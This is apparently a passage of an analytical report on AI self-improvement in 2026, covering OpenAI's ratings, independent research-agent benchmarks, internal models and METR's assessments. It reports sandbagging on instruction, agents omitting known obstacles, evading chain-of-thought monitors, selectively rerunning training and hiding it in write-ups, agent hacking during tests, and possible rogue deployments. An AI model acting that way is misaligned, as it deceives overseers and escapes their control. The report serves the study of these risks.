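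MLE-Bench Revised is the furthest from frontier research. The model trains a predictor on data from machine-learning competitions, and OpenAI ranks the predictor's results on unseen examples against reference solutions. A high rank shows competence in ordinary data science, which a research engineer needs, but the problems are small and contestants have solved them many times.

All five tests measure what the model can do alone on scored tasks. The definition of High concerns the model's effect on every researcher at OpenAI, so it takes judgement to decide the rating from the test results. thezvi considers the tests too thin to give a great picture, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. Outsiders have access only to the tests, though OpenAI's experience may have counted for more in the rating.

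### Why Sol fell short

Sol's lower rating is harder to explain by general ability. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, thezvi found only a very small gap between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. The gap was far wider on NanoGPT. The High rating therefore seems to reflect specific skill at improving training code, which a general index barely measures.

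OpenAI says that many of its employees use Sol as their default model for technical work. Researchers could run five copies of Sol for the price of one Astra, and on tasks where they can easily recognise the best answer, five attempts by Sol may be more useful than one better attempt by Astra. Sol, which is not rated High, could therefore be contributing more to OpenAI's research than Astra, which is. Rating one model at a time cannot capture this, even though the definition of High is about researchers' total gain.

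thezvi sees at least some chance that Anthropic's acceleration partly reflects the company catching up in resources and changing its focus. He notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's original index, after a period in which Anthropic had trailed OpenAI. His explanation would fit METR's lower factor of 1.4 for all developers together, although METR's evidence for Anthropic went beyond the index.

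### The September assessment of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September without a High rating for self-improvement. This follows from the November card, in which GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model with that rating. The earlier GPT-5.6 models also fell below the threshold, according to their system card. The ratings alone don't show how close GPT-6 Astra came or which results determined its rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the seven most important safety points, focusing on the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity and on its alignment. None of the points concerns self-improvement, although OpenAI announced its research intern three days later.

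A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra managed to underperform in tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. There is no sign that it did so on the self-improvement tests, and a model that can sandbag when told to may not do so unprompted. But low scores are now weaker evidence of low ability. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and thezvi suspects that this held down its biology scores. A model cannot fake a high score on NanoGPT in the same way if the evaluators have prevented cheating. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore more trustworthy than its earlier finding that GPT-6 Astra fell short of that rating.

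### What the High rating changed

OpenAI worries about two ways a research agent could cause harm. First, an agent could corrupt work that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. OpenAI says the corrupted work can look ordinary and cause no immediate damage. If it gets past automatic checks and human reviewers, it could undermine the safety measures for later models. Second, an agent could obtain passwords or model weights and run without authorisation.

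Some of the alignment results in the November card are evidence of the first danger. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew of when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Leaving out obstacles can mislead a researcher who relies on an agent's summary of an experiment, whatever the reason for the omission. None of these results shows that the models were trying to sabotage research.

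OpenAI responded with wider monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during training and testing. thezvi grants that the measures are real but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most. It is hard to tell what the High rating itself added, because a model rated High for self-improvement needs much the same protection as OpenAI already had in place by September. After the Critical rating for cybersecurity and its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had started to encrypt copies of Astra, monitor all its tool use and require alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent.

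The *Research acceleration* post contains unusual data on how much restricting one model slows a company's research. After preliminary evidence on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by around 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls will naturally flow to other uses. A High or Critical rating for one model could likewise redirect research without slowing it much, unless the restrictions also covered the chips.

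### Whether an internal model was High earlier

In November, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to meet the High threshold for self-improvement, whereas in September it had called GPT-6 Astra "our first model" to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The narrower November wording does not rule out an earlier internal model that also met the High threshold.

OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so in one sense the company certainly had a High model before the public knew of one. It is unknown how long they had it, when OpenAI first judged it to be High, or whether a different model reached High earlier. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built and then held back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company needed more time to meet its safety standards, and does not mention self-improvement as a reason. The word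 "externally" may just be a legal precaution.

In August, weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, because it thought the public should know of a potential shift. OpenAI is not known to have given similar notice about self-improvement before 17 November. If an internal model had already met the High threshold, the November statement would still be true, and the charge against OpenAI would be that it delayed or withheld the information.

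Such a delay would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position in September, when it argued that companies should have to track their progress towards RSI publicly and promised to remain transparent about its own. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, so it should have dated records for both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It could publish the dates of its two self-improvement ratings without revealing any research secrets.

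## Independent tests of whether AI can do AI research

All five tests behind OpenAI's "High" rating have a correct answer or a score that people fixed in advance. Frontier research often has neither. Between July and October 2026, four research teams published tests of AI agents' research ability, run independently of the developers. The agents did well when they had a clear score to improve, but much worse when they had to invent a method or work out what would answer a question.

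### Building a usable assistant

Post-training is the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this whole stage to ten frontier models, none from Anthropic. Each agent started from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for an hour) and $300 for its own running costs. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. They knew that the result would be evaluated on benchmarks and by people, but not which benchmarks.

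All ten agents produced working assistants. Huang and colleagues scored each agent by the share of the gap it closed between the base model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version, much as Anthropic did in its supervision experiment. GPT-6 Astra trained the best model, which closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks. Because this is a median, the model could still be far behind on several of them. The calculation leaves out four other capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA's version led the base model by ten points or less, because dividing by such a small gap gives meaningless percentages.

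The gap was easier to close than it sounds. The base model had not been trained to end its answers, so part of the gain probably came from teaching it to stop and to reply in the expected form. NVIDIA's version also ran with its reasoning switched off, to match how the agents' models answered. The agents used standard methods: all of them trained their models on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then trained them on preferences between answers. The result is good evidence that agents can carry out a known procedure from start to finish, including tedious parts such as handling memory errors and queues for chips.

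In blind comparisons of answers, people slightly preferred NVIDIA's version to the Astra-trained one. NVIDIA's version was rated 1,182 and the other 1,161, a difference that corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the ratings were one point apart.

In a second stage, each agent got the votes on its own model and three more days to train it. Eight of the ten narrowed their adjusted gap to NVIDIA's version, but the median gain on benchmarks was only two points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's model improved most in the ratings, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

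The experiment achieved less than the arena's name suggests. The agents trained a small model, with about 3 billion parameters active at a time, that could hardly have replaced Astra as the trainer. Nobody asked any of the ten new models to train the next one.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two on eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Without this separation, a model that programs well could make up for poor judgement by trying more things. Each attempt could use a single chip for up to 40 hours.

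Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

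In the study, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant sign of acceleration.

Both can be true because scores usually rise quickly at first and then flatten. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1. One model reaches that score after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, and its successor reaches it after 10 hours and finishes at 1.2. The compute multiplier doubles from 2 to 4, but the final score rises by only 9%. The shorter doubling time therefore describes how quickly models reach a given result, and the longer one describes how good their final results are.

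A company short of chips would benefit greatly from the first kind of progress, but the second is more relevant if it needs results its own experts could not reach at all. The three-month figure also comes from a period of less than a year, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. When the figure is put into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the probability that better research taste alone sets off a runaway rises from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes taste improves as fast in real frontier research as in their small tasks.

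Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by novelty. Most tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part, and none contained a newly invented part. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Forty hours of chip time is probably too little for anyone to invent much, so this test can't show whether models are worse at inventing than people.

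A smaller experiment gives better evidence of the models' limits. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measure of progress, as researchers often do. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but drops are what one would expect if providing a clear score spares the models part of a researcher's work.

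### Finding a new training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, AI agents tried to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward often shows only whether an attempt was right or wrong, so the model learns little about which step failed. SDPO also uses richer feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. It gives the same model its attempt again with that feedback, which changes the model's word predictions where the attempt went wrong. Training then shifts the model towards these better predictions so that it makes them without the feedback. The model acts as its own teacher, with access to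 the feedback as the teacher's only advantage.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on an established method, without internet access. Fable 5 did not improve on it. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its gain was 35% or 15% of SDPO's, depending on how one counts.

If the established method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5 on the most generous count, or 35% of the gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and a faster method could do more training in the same time. Some of Sol's improvement also came from reruns that the task did not permit. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar elapsed times and counted only the permitted improvement, Sol's score was equivalent to 51.5, or 15% of the gain. The 15% figure is the better measure of what Sol discovered.

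The disqualified reruns show how chance can make a useless method look useful. Two training runs with the same method rarely get exactly the same score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method hasn't improved. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

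Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new methods at length, though these achieved little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating rather than confusion, but either way a company would need someone to check every result. The human experts in TasteVal used repetition properly. The best of them measured how much identical runs varied and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

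Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had partly rebuilt SDPO without disclosing it, and Epoch attributes most of the score to memory of the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when given the paper's text. Epoch concludes that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

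The comparison is harsh on the agents because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded, so they competed with one of the field's better ideas rather than an average month of human research. No human team had to find an equally good method with 3,000 GPU-hours, and most would probably have failed. Still, the results of *MLS-Bench* are consistent with Epoch's. Its 140 tasks require agents to improve one part of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement generalises. The agents were still far from reliably beating human methods, and they were better at tuning methods than at inventing them.

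### Answering an open question

In the three tests above, an agent could try to raise its score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without such a score, called a shadow evaluation. It used two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. Each paper's authors stated their central research question without hinting at the answer. An agent then worked on the question and wrote its own paper, which the original authors graded as they would any conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

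One question was whether developers can separate, measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models get worse without warning when the data change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off only when accuracy had dropped, without access to the correct answers for the new data.

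Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional credits for chips. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 (reject) and the paper on tables got a 1 (strong reject).

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

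The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after weak tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agents also sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded to the AI reviewer by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

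The agents did not run out of resources either. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent all its money in just over two days. It reported its negative result honestly, whereas in Epoch's test the same model had left its reruns out of the write-up. This may be because Epoch had asked for a better score, while a NeurIPS paper can report a failure, but two runs are too few to be sure.

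The study has obvious weaknesses, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. To limit their own influence, the researchers released the reviews and most of the records, and they report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

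The more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. NeurIPS also rejects most papers by human researchers, so failing to meet its standard does not show that an agent is worse than a typical researcher. But the very low score from a reviewer who knows the question well and the agents' record of giving up on good ideas after weak tests are together fairly strong evidence that they could not yet run a research project alone.

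### Why the results diverge

The choice of model explains little of the difference between the tests' results. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84, with an interval that includes the human level of 1. In the shadow evaluations, the same model wrote two papers that experts firmly rejected. It had more money and time there than in TasteVal, but no score it could use to check whether an idea was working.

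When a task has a score, the researcher doesn't have to decide what counts as progress. Small improvements are visible, which makes giving up less tempting, and an agent can try a hundred variations and keep the best. Anthropic's agents had the same advantages in the experiments where they beat human ideas for reducing known failures. In open research, someone has to decide whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too weak, and no automatic grader can determine this.

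Epoch's test complicates this explanation, because its agents had a score and still failed. But known methods had already produced most of the easy gains in that test. A model can improve a lot on an untrained assistant by following public recipes, as in RSI Arena, but improving on a strong recent method requires something those recipes don't contain. Success depends on both whether there is a score and how far existing knowledge can raise it.

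Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on the easier work of steady improvement on well-specified goals. If most of it is the easier work, agents could speed up progress a great deal while failing every shadow evaluation. The results are therefore compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mainly because of AI that assists people, but they count against the claim that AI could replace those people now.

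### What developers could reply

A developer could object, with some justification, that outsiders test weaker models in worse conditions. Opus 5.5 had almost three times the compute multiplier of Opus 4.8, and the companies' staff use newer models than either. Kirgis and colleagues also note that they did not use Fable 5 for their main test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch's test, Fable 5's failure there is weak evidence of what the models used by Anthropic's own researchers can do.

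The budgets also differed greatly. The agents in the shadow evaluations had $500 a day to cover their running costs. OpenAI reported on 18 November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and that use at the 90th percentile was $23,000. But a bigger budget might not have helped the agents that left more than half of theirs unspent. In the second stage of RSI Arena, too, the agents used only 2,880 of their 5,051 GPU-hours. Company researchers may get more from their agents mainly because a person notices when an agent has stopped too early or is pursuing a bad idea. If so, their productivity is evidence that agents can assist researchers, but not that they can do research on their own.

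The testers can reply that companies choose what to report. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train Luna, a smaller model, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 does not mention it. The claim is plausible, since the agents in RSI Arena did a similar job in public, but outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed or how often a person stepped in.

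OpenAI's figures agree with the outside tests on the main point. According to its November report, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, although some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers gave them. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that runs finished models. OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

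OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra attributed every central idea to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. Some complained that agents lack research taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Because these researchers use the newest models every day, their accounts make it harder to dismiss the outside results as a product of old models and small budgets.

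A shadow evaluation inside a company would test the objection directly. Every large developer has unpublished projects that are already finished. It could give the original question from one of them to its best internal model, with the budget its own staff would get, and have the researchers who did the work grade the result. An outside evaluator would need to choose the projects and see all the attempts, because otherwise the company could run the test many times and publish only the best result.

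## Unreleased models and their use inside the companies

Independent testers mostly have to use publicly available models, while the companies' own researchers already use newer ones. In 2026 outsiders learned of these internal models from a leak, journalists, METR and occasionally the developers, often after the models had finished training.

### How far ahead the internal models are

On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing a model named Claude Mythos, after a data leak exposed a draft of the company's announcement. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, 12 days after the public learned of the model.

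The 12 days greatly understate the lead in ability. On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. At the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. Anyone who judged the company by its public models in late March was therefore about half a year of progress behind.

If models improve steadily, the gap in ability *g* between internal and public models depends on the pace of progress *r* and on the time *t* for which a company keeps each model to itself:

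$$g = r \times t$$

If a company holds its models for three months before release, its staff are 3.75 points ahead of the public when models improve by 15 points a year. At 28.5 points a year, the same delay puts them about 7.1 points ahead. A company that doubles its pace of improvement has to halve the delay to keep the gap constant. Models arrive in jumps, as Mythos did, so the gap also widens and narrows from month to month.

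METR's November assessment disclosed three more internal models at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The public first learned of Model 2 under that name more than three months after its training ended. METR understood that Anthropic uses different codenames internally, so an outsider who hears of a model from an employee cannot match it to METR's list. thezvi describes points for internal models on METR's chart of benchmark scores, so readers can see roughly how capable the models are despite the redactions.

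According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report referred to two internal models as Agent Model 1 and Agent Model 2. METR's Model 2 finished training in July, so it could be Agent Model 2, but the similar numbering is weak evidence. If they are the same, Anthropic disclosed the model's existence well before November.

Anthropic may have since released one of the three models. Its *Announcements* page dates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, four days after METR's assessment. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, which would fit any of the three. If it is Model 2, Anthropic released it more than three months after training. If it is Model 4, the delay was at most ten weeks and perhaps less than two weeks. If each codename stands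 for a separate underlying model, at least two of them were still unreleased after 9 November. Anthropic could clarify this without revealing anything about its methods.

Google's lead is easier to date. According to TecAdmin, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google employees were reportedly testing in October, came out on 10 November, less than four weeks after Sergey Brin's video, and two more Gemini 4 models followed by 18 November. Brin was therefore probably right that Google was a couple of models ahead, and the models he had in mind may have been ordinary products a few weeks from release.

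OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Outsiders learned from a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that the company had shelved it. They still don't know when OpenAI's staff began using the model or whether the staff stopped, since researchers could still be allowed to work with a model that the company decided not to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. It may build on GPT-6.1, but the version numbers aren't proof of that.

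The public learned of OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model from OpenAI itself, which announced one of the model's results in September and published 722 of its manuscripts in October. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but they cannot tell from the proof how many attempts failed, how much computing power the successful one took or how much people helped.

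| Model | Stage inside the company | How outsiders learned of it | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Training complete by 26 March | Data leak, 26 March | 7 April |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training complete in July | METR, 5 November | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training complete in August or September | METR, 5 November | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training complete in September or October | METR, 5 November | Unclear |
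| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Press report, 28 September | Not on TecAdmin's November list |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | In use by September | OpenAI, September | Not on TecAdmin's November list |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Staff tests in October | Press report, October | 10 November |

Unreleased models are not necessarily advanced. METR's data also included a 2022 model that Anthropic never released, which must be far weaker than anything the company sells today. Developers leave models unreleased because the models are too expensive to run, a better one is nearly ready, or they were built only for an experiment.

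### Fewer safeguards and more computing power

Researchers inside a company can also get more out of a model that the public already has. Access can vary even for a single model, such as the one Anthropic offers as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can pay to use Fable, while Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, goes mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks. Anthropic also limited the earlier Fable 5's ability to do AI research, so the public version may not show what the staff's tools can do.

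They can also run far more copies. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, claims that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary people do. OpenAI's data make this plausible for light users, since a ten-thousandth of its median researcher's $2,400 a day is 24 cents, or about $7 a month. But a business that spends hundreds of dollars a day on agents is much closer to OpenAI's researchers than to a casual user.

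Safeguards on internal models became a public issue in September. Twenty-two researchers published a paper on the 28th about what might happen if automating AI R&D set off an intelligence explosion, the runaway process that Good described in 1965. The lead author was Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI. His co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that the paper treats the explosion as a future risk and warns that AI could soon speed up its own development. Five weeks later, METR found that AI had probably already sped up its own development at Anthropic.

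Two of the companies' senior figures, Pachocki and Clark, signed the warning, which counts against the suspicion that the companies are hiding this risk. But a general warning is easier for a company to make than specific disclosures about its own models, and Chan was much more critical about such disclosures. At a briefing in Washington the day after the paper appeared, he said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He added that the public could not completely trust the companies to tell it how safe their models were. Pachocki and Clark did not endorse these remarks by signing the paper.

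Chan did not point to a specific case, but Gioino gives two that the companies have acknowledged. OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off in the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they hacked three companies during tests. Developers have a good reason to turn off some safeguards in such tests, since they can't measure how well a model would carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try. The test environment then has to provide the protection that the safeguards normally would, and in these cases it failed to.

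Both examples come from tests, not everyday research. Chan's statement is well supported for some of the most dangerous tests but too sweeping as a description of all internal use, since Anthropic does monitor agents on its most-used internal platform. His narrower point, that the evaluations companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they have used a model, is harder to answer. A system card can accurately describe a model behind the filters that customers get, even if staff spent the previous two months using it without them. Companies could fix this by listing the safeguards active at each stage of internal use, which would reveal very little to competitors.

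Anthropic has since proposed limiting internal use. After Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, Dario Amodei wrote that the company wanted to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help create later ones. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, which cites CNN, describes the waiting period as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic could use that time to test the model before it writes code or training data for its successor. Two weeks is a short time to find a subtle flaw, and the wait would not by itself give outsiders any information. To check it, they would need to know when training ended and when the model started work.

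In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the early training of its next model from November to January to gain six weeks for safety and security work. HotNews.ro reports that he called this a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The public heard about this model before its training began, but heard about Mythos through a leak after its training was complete.

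### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

Outsiders seldom get to examine internal models directly. As late as October, TIME introduced a report on the race to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at how the companies were working towards it (Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*). That spring, METR had tried to make such access more routine. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, and the companies supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

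METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. It assessed each company as a whole at a set time instead of waiting for a product launch. That timing suits internal use, because a test at release comes too late to affect what staff have already done with the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. This is METR's opinion of its own work, though its access to the best internal models of four competitors was unusual.

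METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on that basis. The companies received a draft a week before publication and had no right to approve or block the text, though METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements were much more restrictive. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, for example, Anthropic had a veto over the review, which METR published 11 days before the public report.

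Each company could leave METR's project without anyone outside finding out, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore apparently read its private report before deciding. Suppose five companies take part and one learns that its monitoring is far worse than the others'. If it leaves, the public report describes only the four better companies, and readers assume they represent the industry. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did leave, but the project's design would have concealed it. A company that stays can still use the possibility of leaving as leverage when it argues about redactions.

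Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgement. It says that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions, but acknowledges that companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims and that it did not flag all of these. In May, readers therefore had to trust METR about what counted as important, whereas readers of its November assessment of Anthropic knew that most of the best evidence was missing.

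METR said it didn't push harder because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This influenced both the option of a silent exit and how readily it objected to redactions. METR also admitted that it had in some cases "refrained from making an unflattering claim" when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

A reader who commented on the report took this to mean that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, and concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR's stated reason is more respectable, since nobody should publish a claim they can't defend. But METR does not give the number or subject of the omitted claims, so readers cannot tell whether it applied the same standard to flattering ones. If it left out weakly supported criticism but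 kept equally weak praise, the report would be biased towards the companies even though every sentence in it was accurate. METR stands by its conclusions, and by admitting the omissions it disclosed more than most evaluators do about their dealings with the companies they assess.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on ability or safety. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it removed much of the pressure that publicity could have put on the worst of them. The report was somewhat out of date when it appeared, because the assessment period had ended nine weeks earlier, on 16 March, and Anthropic had since released Mythos Preview. METR wrote that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future ones should have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see. It tentatively planned to repeat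 the exercise in late 2026.

### What other developers publish

Apart from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has given the most useful account of how it uses AI in its own research, in DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The report estimates how much the pace of progress has changed, which OpenAI's more detailed September post did not. Google's figures are believable because they make the company look less advanced than its executives had suggested. But the figures end in September, and Google has since released three more models in the same family.

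Meta gave METR the same kind of access as Google did in the spring. But readers of the joint assessment learned little about Meta in particular, because companies could anonymise their information and METR avoided comparisons. An outsider who wants to know how much of Meta's research its models do, or whether that share is rising, would need published figures attributed to Meta.

Elon Musk's xAI was not among the four participants, although METR's *Featured Research* page lists it among the companies that have provided access and free use of models for METR's work in general. Musk has made bolder claims than anyone at Google or Meta. But in his line about each Grok model building the next, he didn't specify how much code the older model wrote, how much time it saved or which decisions people still made. He could say the same of a company whose engineers simply use Grok as a coding assistant.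 DeepMind's unexciting figure for the submissions that staff leave entirely to agents is much better evidence about AI research than Musk's claim.

Chinese developers such as Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run, test and modify those models without the company's permission. Outsiders can study a released Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one. But the weights contain no record of who wrote the training code, how many experiments agents ran or which newer model the staff already use. Not all Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. TecAdmin lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from 16 November, as available only through the company's paid interface.

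Tests of public models cannot fill this gap. The results of RSI Arena are good evidence that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax can do part of a developer's job, but only the companies' own records could show whether they use the models for that work.

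## How the safety incidents of 2026 became public

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got into other people's computer systems, usually during tests. These incidents are a better measure of developers' openness than figures on automated research, because they have dates for when the agents acted, when the developer found out, and when it told the people affected.

A developer may publish an incident long after it happened because poor monitoring delayed its discovery, or because the developer knew about it and waited, keeping the news from people who could have used it. Only the second supports a charge of concealment, although a developer that barely monitors its systems will also have little to report.

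In the table, a dash means that there is no confirmed date or source.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
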